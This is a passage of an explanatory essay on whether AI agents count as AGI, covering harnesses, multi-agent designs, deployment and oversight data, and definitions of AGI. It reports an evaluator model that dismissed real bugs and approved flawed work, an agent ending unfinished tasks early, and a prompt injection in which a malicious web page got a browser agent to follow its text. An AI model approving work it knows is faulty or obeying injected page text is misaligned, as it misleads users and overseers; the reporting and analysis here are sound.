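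Summaries only help within a session. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic said the central difficulty of long-running agents is that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before". Agents usually handle this by keeping notes in a file. When Claude played Pokémon, it recorded maps, achievements, which attacks worked, and how many steps it had spent training each creature. After its context was cleared, it read the notes and carried on with the same plan. *Agentic Design Patterns* (Dao, Lam and colleagues, 2026) presents a model of an agent with a separate subsystem that turns feedback into new knowledge and better strategies. In products such as Claude Code, files of notes do part of that job. The model's weights stay the same, so an agent that loses its notes loses what it had learned on the task.

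A crash can end a long task, as can a full context window. In an early version of Anthropic's hosted agents, the harness, the working files and the record of the session were all in one container, an isolated environment on a server. If the container failed, the session was lost. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains how the company moved the record out of the container, so that a new copy of the harness can read it and resume from the last event. The agent can also use the record to retrieve details that compaction removed from its context.

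### Checking the work and knowing when to stop

Agents are poor judges of their own work. An engineer at Anthropic found that they confidently praised results that a person could see were mediocre. The engineer asked Claude Opus 4.5 to build a program for making retro video games, once with a single agent and once with a harness of three: a planner that expanded the request into a specification, a generator that wrote the code, and an evaluator that clicked through the running program looking for bugs. The single agent's program looked fine, but the characters in the game didn't respond to the controls. The three agents produced a game the engineer could play, but cost more than 20 times as much.

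The comparison used one run of each kind, and the planner had also made the project much more ambitious, so it can't isolate the effect of the evaluator. The logs do show that the evaluator found specific faults, which the generator then had to fix. But the evaluator was also a language model, and in early runs it identified real problems, then dismissed them as unimportant and approved the work. The engineer had to rewrite its instructions several times. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) warns that a checker with no criteria beyond "is this good?" will approve whatever it receives. A software test avoids this problem because the code either passes or fails, which is one reason agents took hold early in programming.

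By default, an agent stops when the model replies without requesting a tool, which may happen too early or too late. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up unfinished work when it seemed to be nearing the end of its context window, which Anthropic's engineers nicknamed "context anxiety". An open-ended request such as "improve this codebase" can instead keep an agent working for a very long time. Groups of agents can also run too long, because a generator cannot satisfy its checker or because two agents keep answering each other's findings without getting closer to a result. Developers therefore limit turns, spending or rounds of revision, and decide in advance what happens at the limit, such as passing the task to a person.

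### Five ways to arrange the decisions

Engineers arrange models and tools in several ways. The arrangement matters to the claim that agents amount to AGI because it determines which part of the system makes the decisions and how much the system could do without any one part.

| Structure | Where the decisions happen | What the system loses without a part |
|---|---|---|
| One general model with tools | In the model, at every step | Without a tool, one kind of action; without the model, everything |
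| A router that picks one specialist | In the router, once per request | Without a specialist, a whole field of work |
| A planner over specialist models | In the planner, which divides and combines the work | Without a specialist, one kind of step; without the planner, any task that needs several specialists |
| An orchestrator with copies of one model | In the lead agent, and in each subagent for its own part | Without a subagent, time and space in the context, but no skill |
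| A fixed pipeline | In code that engineers wrote beforehand | Without a stage, usually the whole result |

Codex is an example of a single general model with tools. *ToolOrchestra* (Su, Diao and colleagues, 2025) measured what tools add to such a model. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many disciplines, GPT-5 scored 35.1% with web search and a code interpreter, and 23.4%, two-thirds as much, without them. But a model without tools can't score at all on a benchmark that consists of calling functions.

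A router reads a request and passes it to one specialist. Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), who favour systems of many agents as a path to AGI, calculate the expected harm from routing mistakes in *Position* by multiplying the chance of a wrong choice by the harm it does. Suppose that each specialist answers 90% of questions correctly in its own field and 20% in other fields, and the router chooses wrongly one time in ten. The system gets 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 83% right. Routing mistakes lower its accuracy by 0.1 × (0.9 − 0.2), or seven percentage points.

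Adding specialists makes it harder for the router to choose the right one. In Liao and colleagues' analysis, the error rate of a neural-network router grows in proportion to √(K/N), where K is the number of specialists and N is the number of training examples for the router. Doubling K therefore requires about twice as many examples to keep the error rate the same. A router also can't combine skills. If a contract dispute depends on a set of accounts, the request goes to either the legal model or the financial one, and neither can do the whole job.

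An agent system can use a language model as a planner that assigns work to expert models with skills the planner lacks. *HuggingGPT* (2023), an early example, used ChatGPT as the planner and took its experts from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Suppose a user wants a spoken description of a photograph. ChatGPT lists the subtasks, works out that the description has to come before the speech, and picks an expert for each subtask from a list. The harness runs the experts in order, and ChatGPT writes a reply based on their results.

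HuggingGPT completed its plan before it ran any of the experts. Su and colleagues' Orchestrator, a small model with 8 billion weights, instead receives the result of each step before it chooses the next, and can take up to 50 turns. It can call a search engine, a code interpreter, models for mathematics and programming, and general models including GPT-5. On Humanity's Last Exam it scored 37.1%, slightly above GPT-5 with basic tools, at about 40% of the cost.

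Most of Orchestrator's 37.1% score depended on the models it could call. Its base model, Qwen3-8B, scored 4.7% with search and a code interpreter. Access to the other models raised this to 30.6% before any special training, which then brought it to 37.1%. When Su and colleagues replaced GPT-5 and the others with models that Orchestrator had not been trained with, its score fell to 22.0%. The new models differed in strength as well as familiarity, so either or both could have caused the drop. Still, Orchestrator is a poor example of narrow experts combining into a general system, because it can pass a hard question to GPT-5, which is already a general model.

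An orchestrator with copies of one model divides up the work to save time and keep its own context short. The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents* describes a lead agent that forms a strategy and starts several subagents to search at the same time. Each subagent begins with an empty conversation. It may process tens of thousands of tokens, but it usually returns a summary of only one or two thousand, so the lead agent's context stays short. If the subagents run the same model as the lead agent, they add no new skills, and the lead agent could do all the searches itself, though more slowly and with a more crowded context.

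The summaries that keep the context short can leave out important information. In Anthropic's example of a system that reviews code, one subagent checks security and another checks the overall design. If the security subagent finds a flaw in how users log in, the design subagent may need that information, but the finding has to pass through the lead agent, which may fail to connect the two.

A fixed pipeline is what Anthropic calls a workflow. A simple code-review pipeline, for example, receives a change, runs a set list of checks and combines the results. It can't add a check when a change looks unusual, even if the models inside it are excellent. Liao and colleagues argue that most current multi-agent frameworks are "static pipeline decompositions based on human priors" and shouldn't be called agentic AI.

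Products often mix these structures. Claude Code is mainly one general model with tools, but it starts subagents when it has to search a large body of code. In the harness that built the game maker, code set the order in which the planner, generator and evaluator ran, while the generator chose its own steps within each stage.

### Why a mixture of experts is a different thing

Many language models contain components called experts, which makes them easy to confuse with systems of specialists. In these mixture-of-experts models, some layers of the neural network have several alternative blocks of weights, which are the experts. For each token, a small part of the layer called the gate selects a few blocks and combines their outputs. This saves computation because most of the weights are unused each time.

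All of this happens within a single forward pass, the calculation that produces the next token. The experts don't receive tasks, call tools or try again after a failure, and none could answer a question alone. Liao and colleagues point out that a mixture of experts and a router both send different inputs to different components. But developers train the gate and the experts together as one network, whereas agents can have separate weights and take many steps. The harness sends text to a mixture-of-experts model and gets text back, as with any other model, so it can use one as the general model, the planner or a specialist in any of the five structures.

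### Standards for connecting tools and agents

An agent's tools often come from other companies. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in 2024, is a common format for offering them. A program called an MCP server lists its tools' names, descriptions and inputs, and any harness that supports the protocol can pass the list to its model. In Bolin's example, a weather server that takes a latitude and longitude appears in the model's list alongside its other tools.

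MCP makes tools easier to connect, but it doesn't make them safe. Codex limits which folders and network connections its own command tool can use, but tools from MCP servers aren't covered, so the servers have to enforce their own limits. In Anthropic's hosted agents, a separate program adds the passwords or access keys to each MCP request. The model and the harness never see them, so a malicious web page can't trick the agent into revealing them. Tool descriptions also take up space in the context, so Claude Code normally loads MCP descriptions only when the model searches for them.

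Agent2Agent, which Google introduced in 2025, is a standard for communication between agents. An agent publishes a description of what it can do, and agents from other companies can send it tasks and follow their progress. An MCP tool typically carries out one specified operation, such as fetching a forecast, while an agent given a task through Agent2Agent may plan many steps of its own. Neither standard makes a model better at choosing which tool or agent to use.

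### How training moves work into the model

Developers can teach a model to use tools by describing them in the prompt, but Su and colleagues found that this often leads the model to choose tools poorly. When they gave GPT-5 a range of other models to call, it mostly called GPT-5-mini, a weaker model from the same family, and its score on Humanity's Last Exam fell from 35.1% to 21.2%. Qwen3-8B instead sent a large share of the work to GPT-5, regardless of cost.

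They trained Orchestrator by reinforcement learning instead. The training tasks took place in simulated settings with their own databases and tools, so that software could check whether an attempt had left the database in the right state. Orchestrator made several attempts at each task. A failed attempt earned a reward of zero, and a successful one earned more if it was cheap, quick and in line with the user's preferences about tools. The training method then compared each attempt with the others in its group:

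A = (R − mean of R) / standard deviation of R

Here R is the reward for one attempt, and A determines how strongly training encourages or discourages the choices in it. If four attempts earn 1, 1, 0 and 0, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the successful attempts get +1 and the failures get −1. If all four earn nearly the same reward, there is little to learn from comparing them, so Su and colleagues discarded such groups. After many rounds, Orchestrator's weights encoded when to call which model, which an engineer would otherwise have had to write as rules in the harness.

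Companies also train their main models to work in a harness. OpenAI trains its models under the same conditions as in ChatGPT and Codex, which keep the model's earlier reasoning and summarise long histories. A harness that discards the reasoning therefore also puts the model in conditions it was not trained for.

As models improve, parts of a harness can become unnecessary. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish early, so Anthropic's engineers cleared its context entirely and started a fresh agent with written handover notes. Claude Opus 4.5 didn't have this tendency, so the resets were no longer needed. The harness for the game maker also divided the work into short stages and checked each one. When Opus 4.6 came out, the engineer removed the stages and had the evaluator check the work only at the end. The new model then wrote code for a music production program for more than two hours while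 staying on task, in a run that took about four hours and cost $124.

Other parts were still necessary. Without the planner, the generator started coding too soon and built a program with fewer features. The evaluator found that the music program's record button switched on and off but didn't record anything. An earlier attempt to remove most of the harness at once also failed to match the original results. The evidence is informal, because the engineer was judging a small number of projects and the model changed at the same time as the harness. But it fits Greg Brockman's remark that instructions OpenAI wrote for earlier models make Astra perform worse.

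Better models also make new kinds of harness possible. Anthropic first gave each agent a single workspace because its earlier models couldn't reliably manage several. It now lets one agent choose among many. The engineer who simplified the coding harness expects the useful designs to change as models improve, but not to become fewer.

Some work has moved to a third place, the model company's servers. In early versions of Codex, when the context grew too long, the user had to start a process in which the model wrote an ordinary summary. Codex now does this automatically through a service that returns an encrypted item, which OpenAI says preserves the model's "latent understanding" of the conversation. The harness stores that item and sends it back but can't read it. So even with the harness's source code, which OpenAI publishes, an outsider can't fully separate what the model retains from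 what the software around it supplies.

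## What deployed agents do

The builders' definitions do not specify how much work people hand to an agent, how long it works before someone steps in, or who checks the result. Surveys and usage data give rough answers. Most of the surveys depend on people who chose to respond, and the largest sets of usage data come from Anthropic and OpenAI, which both sell agents.

### The products on the market

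*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) documents 30 prominent agents available at the end of 2025, chosen from 95 candidates. To be included, a product had to be able to take a broad goal, make at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions, change files or records as well as read them, and adapt to new tasks. The Index excludes products for a single field, such as legal analysis. It therefore covers the more autonomous and general agents on the market.

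Twelve of the 30 are chat applications with tools, including Claude Code and ChatGPT Agent. Five are agents that operate a web browser, phone or computer. The other 13 are platforms that businesses use to build agents for jobs such as updating customer records. Most of the 30 run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so the harness and the tools account for much of the variety.

The Index rates autonomy from level 1, where the user directs the work, to level 5, where the user only observes. Ordinary chat is at level 1, but the research mode of the same product can reach levels 3 to 5. Browser agents are at level 4 or 5. Business agents often run at levels 3 to 5 once deployed, because an incoming email or a changed database record can start them with nobody present. The scale doesn't measure how many kinds of task an agent can do, so an agent that only sorts invoices could be at level 5.

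Developers publish little that outsiders could use to check how well these products behave. Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of safety information on each product, 240 items in all, and found nothing public for 135 of them. Only four products (ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use) had a safety report on the agent itself, not just the model inside it. Only four of the 30 developers sent the researchers substantive comments. The researchers worked from public documents and some demonstrations and did not test the agents, so the autonomy ratings describe how the products are supposed to work.

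### Four kinds of agent in use

Researchers know most about coding agents, because Anthropic and OpenAI record how customers use theirs. A person types a goal, and the agent reads files, edits them and runs commands. In *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), Anthropic analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A typical session had about four exchanges, and each prompt set off around ten actions. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made about 80% of those about how to do it. A user might decide that an online shop should accept gift cards and leave Claude to decide which files to change.

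Claude Code took about five actions per prompt from a novice in the subject and about 12 per prompt from an expert. A model classified users as novices or experts by reading the transcripts. Anthropic left out non-interactive use, in which no person takes part in the conversation. The company calls this a substantial share of activity, and Claude Code probably has the most independence there.

A company that deploys a customer-service agent sets its goal and rules in advance, and the customer supplies only the request. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews, conducted between April and November 2025, with the teams behind 20 deployed systems, some of which dealt with customers. Teams typically let such agents search only certain collections of documents, fixed the sequence of actions, and required a person's approval at critical steps. One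 system helped sales staff with customer care, but the staff talked to the customers themselves. Two others were voice agents that had to answer at the speed of human speech, which leaves little time for anyone to check a reply before the customer hears it.

Browser agents take a goal from the user, then click, type and move between web pages until they finish. ChatGPT Agent does this on a virtual computer hosted by OpenAI and asks for approval before sensitive steps such as paying. According to the Index, Perplexity's Comet has no such approval step, and the user can't easily redirect it once it has started. In 2025 security researchers showed that a malicious web page could get Comet to treat its text as a command. The user may then be the only person who could notice that the agent has stopped pursuing the original goal, and has few ways to intervene.

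OpenClaw, which came up in Huang's podcast interview, is the best-known general personal agent, and Fortune (2026) describes its harness as open source. According to Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026), ordinary people began letting OpenClaw, Codex and Claude Code work on their desktops, manage their calendars, and read and write their files in early 2026. The owner of a personal agent sets the goal, decides what the agent can access and how long to leave it running, and may be the only person who checks the result. Of the four types, personal agents come closest to the unsupervised generalist described in the public claims. They are also the hardest to study, because anyone can run OpenClaw with any company's model, so no single company has a full record of how people use it.

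### How long agents run

In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic measured how long Claude Code worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds. The recruiting search in Sequoia's essay took 31 minutes, about 40 times as long. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, so by January one run in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes.

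Anthropic acknowledges that running time is an imperfect measure of autonomy. A faster model needs less time for the same work, and subagents can shorten a run by working in parallel. The number of users was also growing quickly, and beginners tend to give the agent less freedom, which may have kept the median low.

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) uses more recent data from OpenAI, covering the use of Codex up to June 2026. The lead author and several others work at OpenAI, and two were paid contractors. Weekly users had grown more than fivefold since January, but from a small base. Of the individual account holders who used ChatGPT or Codex in a four-week period, fewer than 1% used Codex, compared with 17.3% of people with business accounts. About 40% of turns in Codex involved no tool, so some of its use is ordinary conversation.

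About two-thirds of outside users never had two Codex agents running at once during the week that Johnston and colleagues examined. At OpenAI, only 10.7% of users ran just one agent at a time, and 28.6% had five or more running at once at some point. The median OpenAI employee had Codex working for two and a half hours on 11 June. An employee at the 99th percentile had about 71 hours of agent work a day, which is possible only when several agents run in parallel. OpenAI's staff know the models well and have no limits on use, so their habits weren't typical of how others worked in June, but they may be an early sign of how others will work.

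People were also asking for much bigger jobs. In December 2025, 2.1% of individual Codex users sent at least one request that a model estimated, from the prompt, would take an experienced person eight hours or more. By May 2026, the share was 25.6%. These figures count users, so someone who sent one such request and hundreds of small ones is part of the 25.6%. The sample covered one in a thousand of the individual users who had agreed to let OpenAI train on their data. The figures don't measure whether Codex completed the tasks.

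### Approval and real checking

Claude Code users gave the agent more freedom as they gained experience. According to Anthropic, people with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and people with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic attributes this to experienced users watching for trouble instead of approving every step. They may also attempt harder tasks, where more goes wrong.

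Claude Code also stopped on its own to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The most common reason was to offer the user a choice between approaches. The agent therefore requested some of the supervision in these sessions.

Anthropic also examined nearly a million tool calls that other companies' software made through its models. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of them, and 0.8% appeared to take an irreversible action, such as emailing a customer. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering. Claude classified the calls, and Anthropic couldn't see whether someone reviewed the work later or whether the actions were only simulated.

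Having a person involved doesn't guarantee that anyone is checking carefully. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic reported that users approved 97% of requests for permission to take an action, but rejected 39% of plans. The company then ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks without knowing what the study was measuring. Partway through, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

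An automated checker blocked 89% of the same commands. In August 2026 Anthropic made this checker the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its plans, and in October it announced the same change for most Claude apps. The experiment supported a change the company wanted to make. The testers also weren't risking their own files, so people may be more careful at work. But several software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they skip the reasoning an agent displays because there is too much of it or it takes too long to read.

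The earlier figures should now be interpreted differently, because Anthropic measured the 45-second median when Claude Code's standard settings made users approve each action. Since August, the new default has automated many of those decisions.

### Workflows sold as agents

Critics of the industry say that many products called agents are workflows, in which code, not the model, fixes the order of the steps. Pan and colleagues provide the best evidence on this from researchers. Sixteen of their 20 cases followed a workflow that the builders had laid out in advance. One system, which helps clinicians get insurers to approve treatment, always looks up the patient's coverage first, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, and then identifies risks. Only one of the 20 could explore freely, and it did so in an isolated environment where its work had to pass automatic checks before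 going any further.

The makers of all these systems described them as agents, so the finding bears directly on the charge, but it doesn't show how common the practice is. Even if Pan and colleagues had picked the 20 cases at random, 16 of 20 would be consistent with a true share of anywhere from about 58% to 92%. They instead started with teams in their professional networks and expanded from there, and most of the teams were in the Americas. They describe their results as qualitative evidence of how practitioners work, not as fixed estimates of prevalence.

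Pan and colleagues also surveyed 306 people who build agents and analysed the 86 responses that described systems in production or on trial. Respondents could skip questions, so each result covers fewer responses. Of 60 systems, 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. The number of steps doesn't show who chose them, although the paper presents these results as further evidence of fixed workflows. A coding agent may choose all four steps it takes to fix a bug, while some of the pipelines in the interviews had more than 20 subtasks in an order engineers had set. The survey shows that people intervene early, but the evidence that workflows are fixed comes from the interviews.

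The Index gives some support to the claim that agents follow a sequence of steps people set in advance, since its 13 business platforms are typically tools for building workflows in which a model acts within individual steps. The claim is mostly wrong for coding agents. In Anthropic's sessions, Claude made most of the decisions about how to carry out the work, and no engineer had written down the order of its edits and tests.

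Pan and colleagues found that teams restricted their agents on purpose, so "relabelled" is also misleading because it suggests that the makers are hiding something. Reliability was the teams' biggest problem, and a fixed sequence is easier to control. Checking the results was difficult too. The builders of the insurance system, for example, may learn of a mistake only when an insurer refuses to pay or a patient's treatment is delayed, while a programmer can run a test within seconds. Among the 31 systems whose builders answered the question, 74% relied on people to evaluate the results, often alongside other methods.

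The models in these systems were often much more general than the jobs they did. Fourteen of the 20 teams used an off-the-shelf model with no extra training and directed it through written instructions. A model that reviews insurance requests in a fixed order could also answer questions about history or write a program, but the system around it limits it to those reviews. A narrow product is therefore weak evidence that its model is narrow, and using a general model does not make a product a general agent.

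### How much freedom companies allowed in 2026

Staufer and colleagues described the market at the end of 2025, and Pan and colleagues finished collecting data a month earlier. Later interviews suggest that companies were using agents more widely but still limited them. *Putting agentic AI systems to work* (Rendtorff-Smith and Harayama, September 2026) describes conversations with practitioners at 25 organisations in 11 countries, including companies that develop the leading models. No organisation reported giving agents unrestricted autonomy. They mostly used agents where someone could verify the result and where mistakes would be limited or reversible, and many required a person to review the work at set points before the agent continued.

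Two other studies found a similar gap between experiments and everyday use. For *Agentic AI in Industry*, Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026) interviewed people at software-producing companies. Participants at four of the companies reported experimental abilities beyond what was in production. The consultations for *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which included insurers, financial firms and online marketplaces, found organisations with several agents each, but as of mid-2026 none had deliberately connected different agents across several business functions. A company with one agent for recruiting and another for accounts doesn't yet have a system that can do both jobs together.

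PYMNTS's *Companies Trust AI’s Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026) reported that every wholesale firm surveyed, 90% of retailers and 85% of construction firms let agents look things up but not carry anything out. In June, Salivio's *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key* (2026) reported on a Stack Overflow survey of 1,100 developers and other technology workers, which found that most organisations limited their agents' autonomy even though use had risen sharply.

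Other surveys found that agents had much more freedom. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *87% say their AI controls need to work better* that more than half of 3,600 decision-makers said their AI could act on its own. In a December survey of 1,754 senior leaders by the consultancy EY and Oxford Economics, 41% said their organisations let agents make or approve material business decisions. Only 6% had EY's recommended monitoring and recovery measures in place across most or all of their agents, according to EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings*.

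Much of this conflict probably comes from differences in the questions and in who answered them. A bank with one agent that approves refunds and 50 that only retrieve documents could truthfully say that its agents make material decisions. Senior leaders may know what company policy permits without knowing how staff use the agents each day. The construction firms and retailers in the PYMNTS survey also do very different work from software companies, where an agent's mistakes are easier to detect and undo.

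Survey answers can also change quickly. In August 2026, 56% of respondents whose organisations deploy autonomous agents told VentureBeat that they already let some changes to live software go ahead with only automated checks, or were preparing to within a year. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that the figure was 75% in July. The fall may reflect a change in who answered as much as any loss of trust. Both figures combine companies that already allow this with companies that only plan to.

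### What "agent" usually means in practice

In most business software, an "agent" is a general model doing a limited job, often following steps in an order that engineers have fixed, with a person who can approve or correct its work. Coding agents are usually closer to the builders' definitions. The model chooses its own steps and may work for minutes or sometimes hours, but a person selects the task, and tests can catch many mistakes. Personal agents such as OpenClaw have a wider range and may have less supervision, but much less is known about how well they do the tasks people give them.

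This is a long way from starting and running a company, the example Huang accepted, or taking over any office job without supervision. The gap exists partly because users choose to limit their agents. Anthropic argues that its models can handle more autonomy than users give them. Although Anthropic sells agents and benefits from this view, it is plausible, because a firm that requires approval for every payment learns little about how the agent would do without it. But the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed limited their agents because they couldn't yet count on them to be right every time.

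## What AGI means, and what each definition says about agents

The argument that agents are AGI starts from the premise that a system able to do a stated range of work is AGI. Some definitions support this premise if the range is wide enough. Others conflict with it however wide the range, because under them AGI depends on how efficiently a system learns rather than what it can already do. Definitions also differ on whether to judge the language model alone or the whole agent, including its harness and tools.

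### Early definitions

Mark Gubrud first used the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 article on military technologies. He defined it as systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and are usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need human intelligence (quoted in Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023, *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*). Morris and colleagues would drop the comparison with the brain, because modern models succeed without learning the way people do.

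Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, coined the same term in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's article. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) reports that Legg suggested it for a book by Ben Goertzel, which came out in 2007. Goertzel told Musser that in the 1990s, if you talked about building real thinking machines, "people thought you were a nutcase". The new name set that ambition apart from narrow AI, such as programs that only play chess.

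The book described AGI as systems with "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control" that could solve a variety of problems and learn to solve new ones that "they didn't know about at the time of their creation". This definition combines range, learning and autonomy. Most later definitions emphasise only one or two of these, which is a large part of why they lead to different conclusions about agents.

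### Success in every possible environment

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as an "agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They turned this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

- π is the agent, meaning any rule that chooses the next action from everything that has happened so far.
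- μ is an environment, which sends the agent observations and rewards. E contains every environment that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

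The weights express Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, but it gives 58 as the fifth. Legg and Hutter wanted agents that expect simple patterns to score higher on average.

Suppose, to keep the numbers small, that chess takes 20 bits to describe and a coin-guessing game takes 5. A machine that plays perfect chess and fails at everything else scores 2⁻²⁰, about one millionth. An agent that gets half the available reward in the coin game scores 0.5 × 2⁻⁵, about 16,000 times as much. For the same reason, Legg and Hutter rank IBM's chess computer Deep Blue below a very basic program that only keeps a table of which actions have earned reward.

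The formula doesn't limit how the agent works inside, so a language model with its tools and notes can count as a single agent. A chess engine would add very little to its score, whereas a file for notes could help in a huge number of environments. But nobody can work out the score, because no program can calculate K for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that this makes it hard to build a practical test. Legg and Hutter defend the definition by arguing that mathematicians find their definition of randomness useful even though no finite set of tests can confirm that something is random.

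The weights are also open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments, but rejects the use of Occam's razor to set the weights. The weighting matters for agents because a real job is a very complex environment and so has a tiny weight. The formula also has no threshold for human-level intelligence. Legg and Hutter suspected that people, whose brains are specialised for human senses, might not score much higher than some learning programs.

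### How efficiently a system learns

François Chollet disagrees with Legg and Hutter that all intelligence should be measured on one absolute scale. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argues that human intelligence is broad but still specialised, much as a fit person can swim, climb and play basketball but couldn't survive on Venus. People are good at finding a short route through a small number of points, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest computer methods. Chollet therefore proposes measuring AI on the kinds of task that people can do.

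Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over some scope of tasks. The measure has to account for what the system already knew (its priors), how much experience it had with the task, and how far new situations differ from that experience. Suppose two programs reach the same standard at a new card game, one after ten games and the other after a million. They have the same skill, but by this definition the first is more intelligent. Without these adjustments, developers could raise a system's score as much as they like by adding training data or built-in knowledge.

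ARC Prize, the organisation that runs Chollet's tests, applies this to AGI, which its *ARC-AGI Series* defines as "a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans". The tests require only knowledge that people are born with or acquire very early, such as that objects persist and that small numbers can be added. They avoid language because it would favour systems trained on a lot of text.

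On this definition the first premise is false. Even a long list of jobs an agent can do doesn't show that it is AGI unless we also know how much training and engineering went into each one. Chollet's definition applies to whole systems, but a harness that engineers wrote for one kind of task counts as prior knowledge and earns no credit. A general tool can earn credit. For example, an agent that keeps notes may need fewer attempts to learn something new. Chollet accepts that external resources make people more general too, but he considers the gain incremental.

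An expert who learns slowly is a problem for the view that intelligence is efficient learning. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, accepts that efficient learning is one sign of intelligence but doubts that it covers everything we intuitively mean by the word. Legg and Hutter considered a similar case when they asked whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. The child adapts quickly but makes mistakes that an adult would know to avoid. They judged intelligence by learning, and called the ability to handle a hard problem immediately "a matter of experience, rather than intelligence". They may be right about the word "intelligence", but a company that needs its accounts done by Friday has good reason to prefer experience.

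### Economically valuable work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". This definition covers whole systems and measures only results. It is the only main modern definition that requires autonomy, so it gives agents the most importance. A model that only answers questions couldn't qualify, however good its answers were.

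Morris and colleagues like the charter's emphasis on results but find gaps. Some abilities, such as emotional intelligence, may have no clear price. The definition also seems to require that a system be put to work, since it produces no economic value until someone uses it. A law could keep a capable system out of a profession, so Morris and colleagues would judge what a system could do if people let it. Companies that use today's agents usually keep a person in charge, and if agents are judged by how they are actually used, that supervision alone could prevent them from qualifying. Whether the charter includes physical work is also unclear. Morris and colleagues think it doesn't, because OpenAI closed its robotics division in 2021.

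*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) objects to any economic test. It mentions reports that OpenAI and Microsoft had treated AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit, and points out that the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent. This is a strong argument against a profit target but a weaker one against the charter, because a single successful product doesn't outperform people at *most* valuable work. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed a test that is closer to a profit target, in which an AI has several months to turn $100,000 into $1 million. Like the billion-dollar company that Lex Fridman described to Jensen Huang, this test could reward one lucky idea.

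In early 2026, Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* interpreted the charter to mean that an employer would prefer to hire an AI for almost any job. He thought this was clearly not the case. He was writing about models such as GPT-5.4, which came before Astra, so his verdict needs checking against newer evidence about real work.

### Comparisons with human ability

The remaining definitions compare AI with people across many mental tasks, including tasks that nobody would pay for. Morris and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind at the time, rate a system on performance and generality. The rating depends on the minimum level the system reaches on most tasks, so excelling at mathematics can't make up for being weak at nearly everything else.

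| Level | Minimum performance | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Virtuoso | 99th percentile of skilled adults | AlphaGo | None |
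| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

"Skilled" refers to people who have the relevant skill, so a system's English writing is compared only with that of fluent, literate adults. Morris and colleagues consider Competent AGI the best match for most earlier uses of "AGI". Such a system would have to handle most non-physical tasks, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. This standard is much higher than the one Forrester used to label Astra "competent AGI".

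Morris and colleagues rate autonomy on a separate scale, from no AI at all to "AI as an Agent", which needs no continuous oversight. They treat the choice of level as a design decision. They expected full autonomy to become practical only with Virtuoso AGI or superintelligence, and gave autonomous personal assistants as the example. By 2026 people were letting OpenClaw run on their own computers. This doesn't show that OpenClaw is Virtuoso AGI, because people can give a system more freedom than its abilities justify.

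The levels are hard to apply. Morris and colleagues offered no benchmark and didn't fix the share of tasks a system must pass, though they expected it to be very high but below 100%. Occasional trivial failures of the kind Toby Walsh predicted for Astra might therefore not disqualify it. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) repeats Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's criticism that the scheme treats systems as either narrow or general. A personal agent that can handle email, travel and spreadsheets but little else doesn't clearly fit either category.

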